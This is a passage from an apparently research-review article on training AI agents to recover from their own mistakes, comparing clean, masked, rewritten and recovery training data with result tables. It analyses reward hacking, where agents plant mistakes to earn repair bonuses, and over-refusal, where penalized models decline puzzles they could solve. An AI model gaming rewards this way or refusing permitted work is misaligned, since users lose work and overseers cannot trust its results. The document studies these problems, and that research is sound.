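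|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Across all 2,250 states, the agents recovered from 102 without a hint, 145 with the warning and 226 with the location. The unaided rate is 4.5%, far below the 52% Duan and colleagues found. The two figures are compatible because Duan and colleagues counted every error, including misclicks the agent fixed at once, while Hu and colleagues kept only errors the agent had left unrepaired, on tasks it had failed in all three attempts. The rates from Hu and colleagues therefore show how well agents recover from their worst mistakes. GPT 5.5's rates are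 based on only 69 states.

Recovery depended heavily on the kind of mistake. Of the 48 unaided recoveries that began right after the error, 33 were from execution slips, such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping, which leave a trace on the screen. None were from planning errors, such as inventing data or working on the wrong records, because a bad plan can produce a normal screen. When the hint gave the location of the error, the agents recovered from 19 planning errors.

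Hu and colleagues conclude that localization is the main obstacle to diagnosis, since the location helped far more than the warning. But repair seems at least as serious a problem in their results. In 1,539 states, the error had spread beyond the application where it began. Agents went back to that application in only 33% of runs without a hint, and in 93% when given the location. But whichever hint they had, they recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they went back. Even the strongest agents failed more than half the time when told where the mistake was.

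### Clean data against recovery data

Hu and colleagues blame the poor recovery of all six agents on training on clean runs. For GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, this is a guess, because their developers have not published the training data. The training experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence.

A procedure called ReRail produces many realistic mistakes with correct repairs. It links short computer tasks into longer ones, so that a figure the agent finds in one application becomes an input in the next. A program computes the correct value for every step in advance. When an agent fails one of these tasks, ReRail compares its run with the correct values to find the error. It then replays the run to some point after the error and has the model in training try to repair the error.

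The model gets up to 24 attempts, with increasingly detailed hints. If they all fail, a stronger model gets one attempt. ReRail keeps the first repair that passes an automatic check and deletes the hints, so the example shows a model diagnosing and fixing the error unprompted. This produced 8,577 examples, and the model itself made the repair in 78% of them.

Fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce the repair, given the instruction and the history that contains the mistake. As with masking, the mistake itself is never a training target. Like DAgger, ReRail teaches the right action in situations that follow an agent's mistakes.

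Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on this data and, for comparison, another on clean demonstrations containing the same number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They tested both versions on the model's own 571 failure states, without hints, and on the original tasks from a clean start.

| Training data | Noticed the error | Recovered | Success from a clean start |
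|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.8% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Clean demonstrations | 22.2% | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Recovery examples | 31.9% | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Recovery examples from unchecked task chains | 23.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |
| Recovery examples with the hints left in | 17.0% | 7.4% | 11.1% |

The clean demonstrations made the model better at the tasks but no better at recovering. It recovered from 2 of 571 states (0.35%), compared with 59 (10.3%) after training on data that included mistakes and repairs. The amount of data was the same, so the difference must come from what the data contained. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's skill rather than from the mistakes, since that model wrote about a fifth of the repairs.

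This result shows that training on clean data did not improve recovery, but it does not show that the training reduced it, because a model that recovers in only 2 of 571 attempts has almost no ability to lose. Testing for harm would require taking a model that recovers well and fine-tuning it on clean runs.

Training on recovery examples also raised success from a clean start more than training on clean demonstrations did. This makes sense if most long runs include a mistake. On two other sets of computer tasks, success rose from 24.1% to 34.9% and an overall score rose from 6.8 to 14.1 out of 100. None of these test tasks came from the collection used in training, so the benefit was not limited to familiar tasks.

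Training on the unchecked task chains gave the highest recovery rate in the table, but Hu and colleagues found that the resulting model tended to redo earlier work indiscriminately. Every state in OS-RecoveryEval contains an error, so an agent that always treats its earlier work as wrong will score well. On a normal run, the same habit wastes time and can spoil correct work. This problem shows up as lower success from a clean start, so an evaluator needs to measure both that and the recovery rate.

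### Where recovery still collapses

Training on recovery examples helped most when the mistake was recent. The model recovered from 16.2% of states right after the error, 14.3% after 5 steps, 9.7% after 10 and 5.0% after 15. After 20 or 25 steps, it recovered from none of the 95 states.

Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to memory. Screenshots take up so much room that the agents keep only the latest 20, so 25 steps after an error they no longer have the screenshot showing it. Lack of practice is a less likely explanation, because ReRail also tried to build examples at these distances, though it had to discard every state that neither model could repair.

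Without hints, none of the six agents recovered from any of the 180 states at 25 steps. Hu and colleagues describe this as an abrupt drop, but the samples are too small to confirm that. The three strongest agents had recovered from only 3 of 30 states at 20 steps, so 0 of 19 at 25 steps could be part of a steady decline.

An agent that has lost the screenshot can still reopen the application and check. Better training might teach it to do this, or it could keep notes as it works. Hu and colleagues also suggest letting agents restore the computer to an earlier state.

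### Twelve tasks, three kinds of training data

*RS-Claw-Evolution* compares training on error-free runs with training on runs that include repaired mistakes. The agents are small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), that write Python code to analyse satellite data. Each model was trained on 1,200 successful runs, 100 for each of 12 tasks, and then tested on 176 other tasks.

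The three training sets differed in how they treated mistakes. One contained only error-free expert runs. The second contained runs in which a teacher model made and repaired mistakes, and the student learned to imitate every step, including the mistakes. The third contained the same runs with the faulty steps masked.

The error rate in the table is the share of an agent's turns that caused a visible error, such as a crash or a breach of the task's rules.

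| Training data | Accuracy, 4B | Error rate, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Error rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistakes and repairs, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Mistakes and repairs, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Models trained on error-free runs became more accurate, but a larger share of their turns went wrong than before training. Models that had seen mistakes and repairs made fewer errors, even when they had also learned to imitate the mistakes. Imitation alone should make mistakes more likely, so learning from the repairs apparently more than offset that effect.

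The datasets also differ in how they were made, however, which weakens the comparison with error-free data. For the error-free runs, people checked the code by hand and a 32B model then wrote the reasoning. For the other two sets, the 32B model worked through the tasks itself, with hints that the researchers later removed. Reasoning written for existing code may not teach students to work out the next step as well, and hand-checked solutions may be less varied. Either difference could have hurt the students' performance even if training on mistakes had no benefit. A fairer test would use only the 32B model's own runs and compare training on those with mistakes to training on those without.

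The test of masking was fairer because the masked and unmasked sets contained identical runs. Masking lowered the error rate by 5.3 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger. Accuracy rose only slightly, with the smaller model completing 7 more of the 176 tasks and the larger model 3 more.

The error rate also reflects more than recovery. A model that makes one mistake and then repeats it nine times because it can't recover has as many faulty turns as a model that makes ten different mistakes and fixes each one at once. The rate also misses mistakes that produce no visible error. To measure recovery itself, the researchers would have had to count how many errors each agent repaired, as Duan and colleagues did.

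### Practice on the model's own failures

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own mistakes, like the learner in DAgger, but it gets a score instead of an expert's corrections. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward raised the accuracy of the 4B model trained with masked fine-tuning from 41.5% to 58.5% and cut its error rate from 31.6% to 10.3%.

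The full version of the method also penalized errors. A successful run earned 10 points, minus 0.25 for each error and 0.1 for each turn, and a failed run could earn partial credit for progress. In successful runs, the method also cancelled any penalty on repair steps and any credit for faulty ones. Accuracy reached 65.9%, and the error rate fell to 6.1%. Without the cancelling, accuracy was 63.1% and the error rate was 7.7%. A small penalty for errors is therefore compatible with good results, at least when training doesn't penalize the repairs. The penalty's own effect is unknown because the researchers added it together with the partial credit.

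In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model needs to see evidence of its failures during reinforcement learning. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B, fixes reported problems in software projects. When its patch (a set of code changes) fails the project's tests, the agent gets a second attempt. It starts again from the original code and sees the rejected patch and the test results.

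In one version of the training, Liufu and colleagues removed this evidence. The model still got a second attempt after a failure, but it was given only the original problem. The researchers then tested all the models on the same 500 problems, with the evidence available.

| Training | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within two attempts | Second attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
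| Single attempts only | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Second attempts without the evidence | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Second attempts with the evidence | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Removing the evidence cut the success rate of second attempts from 19.0% to 12.6%, but cut that of first attempts by only 1.3 points. A developer who measured only first attempts would hardly have noticed the loss.

The experiment covers only part of recovery, because the project's tests detect the failure for the agent and the reset repairs any damage. The agent only has to work out from the evidence what was wrong and write a better patch. Liufu and colleagues averaged over three rounds of testing but did not repeat the training, so some of the difference could be due to chance in a single training run.

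They also found that showing a model evidence of its failure can make its second attempt worse. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 13.7% on its second attempt when it started afresh and 11.6% when it saw what had gone wrong. After training on single attempts, the scores were 18.6% and 15.7%. Only the model that had practised with the evidence did better with it, scoring 19.0% against 17.0% without it. This lends some support to Xu and colleagues' view of failed code as contamination, at least for small models that haven't learned to use it.

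When the fully trained model saw its rejected patch without the test results, 15.7% of its second attempts succeeded, slightly fewer than when it saw neither. Adding the test results raised this to 19.0%. Like the people in the human experiments, the model benefited from a mistake when it could find out what had gone wrong.

Liufu and colleagues also tested rewarding a failed first attempt when the second attempt succeeded. Normally, the first attempt still scored 0 in that case, but in this version of the training both attempts scored 1. Second attempts succeeded 17.7% of the time with the shared reward and 20.4% without it, in a single round of testing. The gap is small, but it is consistent with the masking result, where the models also did best when training let them see the failure without rewarding it.

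## The case for removing, rewriting or masking mistakes

The experiments on masking and on shared rewards both supported letting a model see a failure without rewarding it. Many developers go further and remove the failure from the record. Their reasons are better than the recovery experiments might suggest.

### What a repaired mistake can cost

When an agent makes a mistake, repairs it and succeeds, training on that run reinforces the mistake along with the steps that led to success. In reinforcement learning, failed attempts that contain the same mistake offset much of this effect, but fine-tuning only on successful runs leaves those attempts out.

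Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward doesn't discourage mistakes that the agent later repairs. An agent that always fixes the version conflicts it causes gets the same reward as one that avoids them, so training gives it no incentive to read the notes first.

Xu and colleagues argue that errors contaminate the context. As evidence, they show that bursts of failed tool calls during training coincided with flat or falling scores on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition for secondary-school students. But a model that got worse during training for some other reason would also write more broken code and get more answers wrong, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

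The remaining worry is that agents can learn bad habits from successful runs. *GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of agents that analyse floods, fires and other disasters from satellite data. A coordinating agent hands each subtask to a specialist with a "contract" that specifies the output type, the evidence to use and the format. A run can still reach the right answer after one agent breaks its contract, because a later agent makes up for it. Hasan and colleagues argue that imitating such runs teaches agents to tolerate violations, which does damage when conditions change.

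Suppose an agent measures a flood without checking which areas were already under water. In a region without lakes or rivers, its answer happens to be right, so a filter for successful runs keeps the run, and an outcome reward gives it the same score as a run that included the check. A model that learns to skip the check will then overstate the flood in a region that has a lake.

Hasan and colleagues replace each faulty action with a correct one before fine-tuning. A teacher model proposes the replacement, and a program checks that it follows the rules, runs properly and agrees with the reference answer. They don't change the situation in which the agent erred. Some of those situations result from earlier trouble, such as an agent repeating itself or referring to a file that no longer exists. The method is therefore closer to DAgger, where an expert labels the correct action in situations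 the learner reached, than to training on flawless runs.

Fine-tuning on the corrected actions raised the share of correct answers from 22.9% to 82.4% and cut the share of runs in which a broken constraint materially affected the work from 81.7% to 11.8%. But both comparisons are with a team that had no fine-tuning. Hasan and colleagues did not train a team on uncorrected successful runs, so they did not test their claim about compensated violations. Their second benchmark is also a weak test of changed conditions, because they trained on some of its training examples.

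### Rewriting a run so that the mistake never happened

CLEANER, a method from Xu and colleagues, removes the situation as well as the action. They used it in reinforcement learning to train models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters to solve problems by writing and running Python code. When code fails, the model writes a correction in a temporary copy of the history that includes the error message. CLEANER then rolls the real history back to before the failure and inserts the correction, with either the original reasoning (a shallow replacement) or new reasoning (a deep one). Training uses the probability of the corrected code, recomputed given the cleaned history.

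The recomputation is necessary because the model wrote the correction after reading an error message that the cleaned history no longer contains. If h is the history before the error, h̃ is the same history with the error added, r is the reasoning the procedure kept and c′ is the corrected code, then π(c′ | h̃) generally differs from π(c′ | h, r). In the installation example, the model might name the right release with a probability of 0.9 after reading the conflict message and 0.05 without it. When the run earns a positive advantage, training raises the second probability, which in effect teaches the model to imitate what it would write if it had seen the message.

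Cleaning the history this way is mostly harmless for mathematics. An interpreter error about a missing import or a wrong index gives the model information it could have known already. In Xu and colleagues' formal description, the interpreter's output also depends only on the code just submitted, so failed code leaves nothing to clean up. On a user's computer, however, a failed command may have changed some files before it stopped. The cleaned history would then not match the machine's actual state, unless the procedure restored the machine too.

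### What the rewriting achieved

Xu and colleagues compared their 4B model with one trained the same way but without the rollback. In the table, GPQA is a set of hard science questions and LiveCodeBench v6 is a set of programming problems. Pass@16 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | No rollback | Rollback in training and testing | Rollback in training only |
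|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 84.4% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 84.2% | 84.1% | 84.3% |

The headline gain of 7.7 points on AIME 2025 is inflated because the rollback was also running during the test, which gave the model extra tries at failed code that the baseline did not get. With the rollback off, the AIME gain falls to 5.2 points and the gain on LiveCodeBench v6 disappears. The lack of a gain on v6 is surprising for a method aimed at faulty code, although the score on the full LiveCodeBench collection rose from 49.5% to 54.9%.

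The benefit of rollback also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. When Xu and colleagues halved it, the baseline scored 63.3% on AIME 2025 and the model trained with rollback scored 64.2%, so most of the gap at the higher rate came from the baseline doing badly there. This could still favour the method, since cleaner data may make faster training safe. On AIME 2024, the gap at the lower rate was a more convincing 3.9 points.

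The 4B model's pass@16 did not change on AIME 2025. It became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it did not solve a wider range of problems. The 7B model's pass@16 rose from 46.3% to 54.7%, so its range did widen.

None of these tests measures recovery, because none begins with a planted error or counts how many errors the model repaired. The test with rollback turned off comes closest, since the model then has to deal with its own failed code. Its accuracy fell by no more than 2.5 points, which could mean that it recovers well or that it rarely needs to recover.

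Counting errors would help to decide between these possibilities. Xu and colleagues show failed tool calls dropping to very low levels during training, but they appear to count only the failures left in the cleaned trajectories, after the procedure has deleted the corrected ones. Such a count would fall even if the model wrote as much broken code as before.

They were evidently concerned about recovery, since they left 30% of the 7B model's runs uncleaned, though they did not do this for the 4B model. They do not report a version of the 7B model with every run cleaned, so it is unclear whether the precaution was needed or whether 30% was enough.

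Xu and colleagues also suggest that developers could leave the rollback on when people use the agent, because it adds less than 10% to the running time. The agent's reports would then omit the deleted errors, but this would not count as concealment, because the agent would no longer have the information. A user who wanted to know about the failed attempts would need a separate log.

### Using the deleted errors as bad examples

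Xu and colleagues collected thousands of failures paired with their corrections, and also tried using the failures as negative examples. They used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour each correction over the corresponding failure. They applied this method only to the code, not the reasoning, and combined it with their usual reinforcement learning.

The model got slightly better at repairing individual pieces of code, but no better at solving complex problems. Late in training, its performance collapsed. Xu and colleagues suggest that most failures by then came from faulty reasoning, so penalizing only the code created a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its code. They also suspect that the penalty discouraged the model from writing complex code.

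They did not test these explanations, and a different way of combining the two training signals might have worked. Still, the result suggests that a precisely aimed penalty is not necessarily safe. The penalty applied to code that had definitely failed, with a working correction beside it, and it did more harm than leaving the failure out.

### Dropping failed runs is a separate decision

Filtering for successful runs keeps mistakes the agent repaired, while filtering for error-free runs removes them, so evidence about one filter isn't enough to judge the other.

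*Terminal-Universe* tested the effect of training only on successful runs. A teacher model attempted programming tasks within a single project, as well as harder ones that required studying a second project and carrying some capability over from it. The study then fine-tuned a 27B model either on all the runs or only on those that passed every test, and scored it six times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

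| Training tasks | Runs used | Number of runs | Score (± spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | All | 35,100 | 56.0% ± 3.3 |
| One project | Successful only | 25,400 | 56.4% ± 2.6 |
| Two projects | All | 7,100 | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Two projects | Successful only | 3,500 | 55.4% ± 2.7 |

On single-project tasks, dropping the failures made no detectable difference, though it cut the training data by over a quarter. On two-project tasks, it raised the score by 2.2 points with half the data. If the spreads are standard deviations, that difference is about one and a half standard errors, which is only suggestive. An effect on the harder tasks is plausible because the teacher failed about half of them, leaving a much larger share of bad examples in the unfiltered set.

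The same developers deliberately preserved repaired failures. They created sessions in which a simulated user asks for one change after another. If the agent's work fails a hidden test, the user describes in ordinary language what isn't working, and the agent tries again. The developers removed any failed rounds at the end of a session but kept failures that the agent later repaired. Nearly 70% of the 3,079 sessions contain at least one repaired failure.

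Adding these sessions to the single-project data raised the score on a benchmark of long sessions from 18.4 to 21.0. When the sessions were generated without the hidden tests, so that the user could not reliably tell what was wrong, the score reached only 18.8.

Zou and colleagues show that even failed runs can be worth keeping. Under the criteria they published in October 2026, errors that the agent corrects are acceptable, and ruling out an approach that cannot work counts as progress even if the task later fails.

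This filter removed only 7% of the runs, although the teacher had failed half the attempts in a sample of 100 tasks. If that sample is typical, about 1,300 of the 2,852 remaining runs were failures. A 27B model fine-tuned on them scored 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same base model scored 58.1% when fine-tuned on the full version of *Terminal-Universe*, which has 11 times as many runs. The tasks and teachers were different, so the higher score can't be attributed to the filter. But the model evidently did well even though, by this estimate, nearly half of its training runs were failures.

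### Learning the repair without imitating the fault

Masking is a compromise between keeping mistakes and deleting them. ROME's training masked each response that triggered a tool error, but this method misses mistakes that produce no error message.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, avoid the problem by masking an entire failed attempt. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt command-line tasks in a virtual machine, and they kept a snapshot of the machine from the end of each failed attempt. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from each snapshot. It could read everything the small model had done and was told that the attempt had failed, but it got no details from the hidden tests.

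Detailed instructions told the stronger model to inspect the state it had inherited, reread the task, diagnose the failure and decide what to keep, repair or discard. Xie and colleagues kept about 10,000 recoveries that passed the tests, broke none of the task's rules and did not get stuck in loops. Then they removed the detailed instructions and fine-tuned the small model on part of this collection with the loss

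L = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, h_f, r, y_<t) ]

where x is the task, h_f is the history of the failed attempt, r is a short message announcing the failure, and y is the stronger model's recovery. The sum runs only over the recovery. Nobody has to decide which of the small model's steps were wrong, because none of them is a training target. The cost is that the good steps in the failed attempt aren't targets either.

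During the reinforcement learning that followed, the system could save the model's failure on an ordinary task and later have the model try 16 times to recover from it. The system used recent failures first, so that the model practised on mistakes it was still making.

| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
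| Reinforcement learning with recovery tasks | 34.8% |

The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gap between the last two rows is about six tasks. Xie and colleagues also report no comparison with fine-tuning on the stronger model's clean runs. Some of the overall gain probably has little to do with recovery, because the score on AIME 2025 also rose by 20 points, and solving mathematics problems doesn't involve repairing a broken machine. Learning from a stronger model and reinforcement learning in general could both raise that score.

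Their error analysis is more direct evidence. A language model judged whether agents recovered after five kinds of error, and people checked its judgments. The model trained on recovery tasks did better than the others on all five, but it recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except tool misuse. Misusing a tool usually produces a visible error, while a bad plan or an inadequate check does not. The training may partly explain this pattern, because the message "Your previous attempt failed" means the model doesn't have to notice the failure itself.

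*Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning, without tools or a stronger teacher. The researchers had their models attempt 3,000 problems eight times each. They cut each failed solution in half, had the same model continue from that point up to five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They then masked the first half during fine-tuning, so the model was trained only on the continuation.

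For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of solutions that were correct from the start. The models trained on recovery data scored higher on all seven tests at both sizes, though usually by only one to three points. On AIME 2025, for example, the 7B model scored 37.5% with recovery data and 34.7% with correct solutions.

This comparison is fairer than most, but it has two weaknesses. The first half of a failed solution may contain no error, in which case the model only learns to finish a correct start. The recovery examples also come only from problems the model got wrong at least once, while correct solutions come more often from easy problems, so the small gains could come from training on harder problems.

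Chen and colleagues also claim that training on correct solutions stops working as the data grows, while training on recovery data keeps helping. With 10,000 examples, the model scored 30.0% on AIME 2025 after training on correct solutions and 43.3% after training on recovery examples. But the recovery set at that size included a second round of examples, made from problems the model had failed to recover on in the first round. With first-round examples alone, the score fell from 40.0% at 8,000 examples to 33.3% at 10,000, much like the decline they criticize in training on correct solutions.

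A mixture of 4,000 correct solutions and 6,000 recoveries beat an equally large set of either kind alone on four of five tests, which is the more useful result for developers. A model trained only on recoveries may learn to treat everything it reads as containing a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that after recovery training, "I was wrong" appeared 88 times in their model's output on one test, against 60 for the comparison model. They take this as a sign of reflection, but they did not check how often the model had been wrong. Including runs with nothing to correct should limit false alarms.

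### Could rewarding repairs reward planting mistakes?

When a developer rewards an agent for repairing mistakes, a run with a mistake and a repair can score higher than a run with neither. If it does, reinforcement learning will make such runs more common, whether or not the agent intends to cheat.

Suppose success is worth 1 and each repaired mistake earns a bonus b. The extra steps cost c, and a repair fails with probability q, which loses the task. For an agent that would otherwise have succeeded, planting a mistake changes the expected reward by

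(1 − q)b − q − c

If repairs fail 30% of the time and the steps carry a penalty of 0.02, planting a mistake increases the agent's expected reward only when the recovery bonus is above about 0.46. If repairs fail 5% of the time, a bonus above 0.074 is enough. This threshold falls as the agent gets better at recovery, so a bonus that was safe early in training may not stay safe.

The simplest answer is to give no bonus (b = 0). Planting a mistake can then only lose reward, while repairing a genuine one still earns reward because it turns a failure into a success. Xie and colleagues do this, and they also score recoveries separately. A failed attempt gets no reward and counts against the agent in its own group. The system puts later recoveries from that saved failure in another group and compares them only with each other. A successful recovery reinforces what the model wrote during the recovery,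 not the steps that caused the failure. When a failed first attempt did share the reward of a successful second one, in the experiment by Liufu and colleagues, the results were slightly worse.

A developer who wants to reward repairs during a run can make the penalty for a mistake at least as large as the reward for fixing it, so that an agent gains nothing by breaking things and repairing them. Scoring the state of the work instead of the act of repairing it has the same effect. If fixing a file raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, then breaking it must have lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.6, and the two changes cancel out. This only works if the scoring catches the damage when it happens. Otherwise, an agent could still gain reward by breaking something unnoticed and then fixing it visibly.

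Hasan and colleagues make detours expensive. Their reward for each agent is

R = R_task + λ_C R_C + λ_E R_E

where R_task rewards success, R_C rewards keeping to the contract, and R_E subtracts points for every step and for repeated actions, unnecessary replanning and recovery loops. The λ terms are weights. A planted mistake would lengthen the run and could set off a loop, so R_E works against it. But R_C adds up over an agent's steps, so each additional step that follows the contract brings in more reward. If the penalty for length is too small, an agent can profit from any excuse to take more steps, including a repair. This apparently did not happen, since the average number of tool calls stayed at about 4.9 after reinforcement learning.

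Penalties on detours also fall on genuine repairs, which take as many steps as staged ones. They also penalize an agent for stopping to check a suspicious result. Leaving out the bonus avoids planted mistakes without this side effect, so it seems the better default.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Xu and colleagues found that deleting mistakes helps, while keeping them helped in the experiments with ReRail and *RS-Claw-Evolution*. The methods were compared with different baselines, which partly explains the conflict. Xu and colleagues' baseline gives a failed piece of code the same credit as its correction. Their method did better, which shows that crediting mistakes is harmful, and the results of the masking experiments support this. But Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with one that leaves the failed code in view and withholds the credit, so their results don't show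 that the model is better off never seeing the failed code.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Accuracy from a clean start goes up if an agent makes fewer mistakes or if it repairs more of them. Success from a planted error depends on repair alone. Take two imaginary agents, and suppose that any unrepaired mistake loses the task:

| | Tasks with a mistake | Mistakes repaired | Success from a clean start | Success from a planted error |
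|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Agent B | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

B would score higher in a study that measured only accuracy from a clean start, while A would score higher in a study of recovery. Cleaning could turn A into B, and this would show up as an improvement in the tests that Xu and colleagues ran.

B is the better choice only if mistakes stay rare. On longer or less familiar tasks, where almost every run includes a mistake, B would fail almost every time, while A would still succeed in about half of runs. Short mathematics problems with an interpreter that reports errors immediately are close to the best case for cleaning, and hours-long work on a machine where errors leave damage behind is close to the worst.

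To compare the treatments properly, researchers would have to prepare the same set of runs in several ways, with the mistakes left in, rewritten or masked, or with the whole run dropped. They would then train copies of the same model on each version and test every copy from a clean start and from planted errors. Until someone does this, rewriting is easiest to justify for mistakes the agent already had the information to avoid. When the agent could only have learned the right step from the error, masking is safer because it keeps the evidence needed to understand the repair.

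## Whether penalties discourage exploration

When an agent can learn the right step only by risking an error, a penalty for errors reduces the reward it can expect from trying. Whether it still tries depends on the size of the penalty and on what else it can do.

### Useful probes and random errors

Exploration means trying an action whose result is uncertain. In the installation example, an agent that doesn't know which release will work could do a dry run, which reports conflicts without changing anything. The dry run is useful because the agent will act differently depending on the result. A mistyped command can also fail, but the agent learns nothing about the task from that failure. A penalty on failed commands discourages both, because it counts the two kinds of failure equally.

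A model also explores across training, when it tries different approaches to the same task. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce an approach that the model tries at least once. Researchers often measure this variety with scores such as pass@16, because 16 identical attempts are no more useful than one.

### When declining pays better than trying

Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p). This beats declining only if

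p > λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty, the model should always answer. The threshold for answering is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.83 at λ = 5 and 0.91 at λ = 10. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore answer at λ = 1 and decline at λ = 5.

The result depends on the model being able to decline to answer. If it has to answer, its best choice is the answer most likely to be right, whatever the penalty. In that case, the size of the penalty makes no difference in group relative policy optimization, because the method rescales the rewards in each group. A right answer gets the same advantage whether a wrong one scores 0 or −10.

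### What a failed probe is worth

An agent's choices are usually less stark, because a failed command can help it complete the task. Suppose an agent that guesses which release to install completes the task 60% of the time, and one that does a dry run first completes it 90% of the time. The dry run fails half the time, and each failure costs a fixed penalty c. If success is worth 1, the dry run pays when

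0.9 − 0.5c > 0.6

so any penalty below 0.6 leaves it worthwhile. In general, a probe pays when its chance of failing, multiplied by the penalty, is less than the improvement in the chance of success.

The reward that Jin and colleagues used deducts 0.08 for the failed installation, which would not deter this probe. But if the agent already succeeds 95% of the time and a dry run would raise that to 98%, the limit is 0.06, and a penalty of 0.08 means the dry run lowers its expected reward. Penalties therefore discourage precautions first where the agent is usually right. Skipping those precautions may be sensible, unless the rare failure destroys a user's files and the reward counts it the same as any other failure.

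Rescaling the rewards within a group can lower the limit further, since even a tiny penalty counts heavily when every attempt succeeds.

One remedy is to penalize only the failures that give the agent no new information. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, subtract a fixed amount whenever a step returns text that the agent has already seen in the same run. Under this rule, a failed dry run would be penalized only if the agent repeated it. They designed the penalty for agents that get stuck in loops. They report higher success rates and fewer invalid or repeated actions than earlier methods in a simulated household and online shop.

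The rule suits those settings better than a real computer. An agent that reruns a project's tests after a change may get the same output as before. The rule would penalize this check even though it shows that the change broke nothing. Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, since it doesn't control what the environment returns. But on a command line the agent has some control over the output, so it could avoid the penalty by adding the time of day to every output.

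### Training models to decline

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with the three-way reward described above, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They gave copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copies differed mainly in λ.

Without a penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With the penalty λ set to 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models trained at these settings declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart. At λ = 20, the model declined everything. Further training can't easily reverse this, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts when it declines in all of them.

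On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right in 40.6% of attempts and wrong in 48.4%. The model trained with a penalty of λ = 1 was wrong in only 7.8%, but it declined to answer in 70.3%, so it was right in at most 21.9%. The model trained with λ = 5 declined every time.

Declining was correct under the reward, since 40.6% is below even the lowest threshold of 50%. How well declining serves the user depends on whether someone can check the answer. With a reliable check, three independent attempts, each with a 40.6% chance of being right, would produce a right answer about 79% of the time, while a model that always declines would never produce one. Much of an agent's work can be checked this way, for example by running tests.

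Some models also declined when the reward favoured answering. Mohamadi and colleagues list three puzzles that the model solved in at least 98% of attempts without a penalty but declined 69–78% of the time at λ = 10, where the threshold is 91%. They picked these as striking cases, so the list doesn't show how common the problem is. On one of the three, the model followed the same reasoning as in a successful attempt but gave up one step before the solution.

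Part of the reason may be a second penalty. A response that exceeded 4,096 tokens or broke the required format lost half of λ. At λ = 10, exceeding the limit lost 5 points, while a right answer earned 1. A model that would either finish correctly or exceed the limit needed a chance of finishing above 83% to justify continuing. This fits the explanations the models gave. Of the 44 refusals that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, and only 14% came after the reasoning had reached an actual impasse.

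On another puzzle, though, the penalty led to more right answers. The model was wrong 93.8% of the time without a penalty, but right 42.2% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 1, the model could also still solve many of the puzzles it declined. When the researchers asked again each time it declined, up to 64 times, its share of right answers over all puzzles rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a similar pattern on competition mathematics:

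| λ | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

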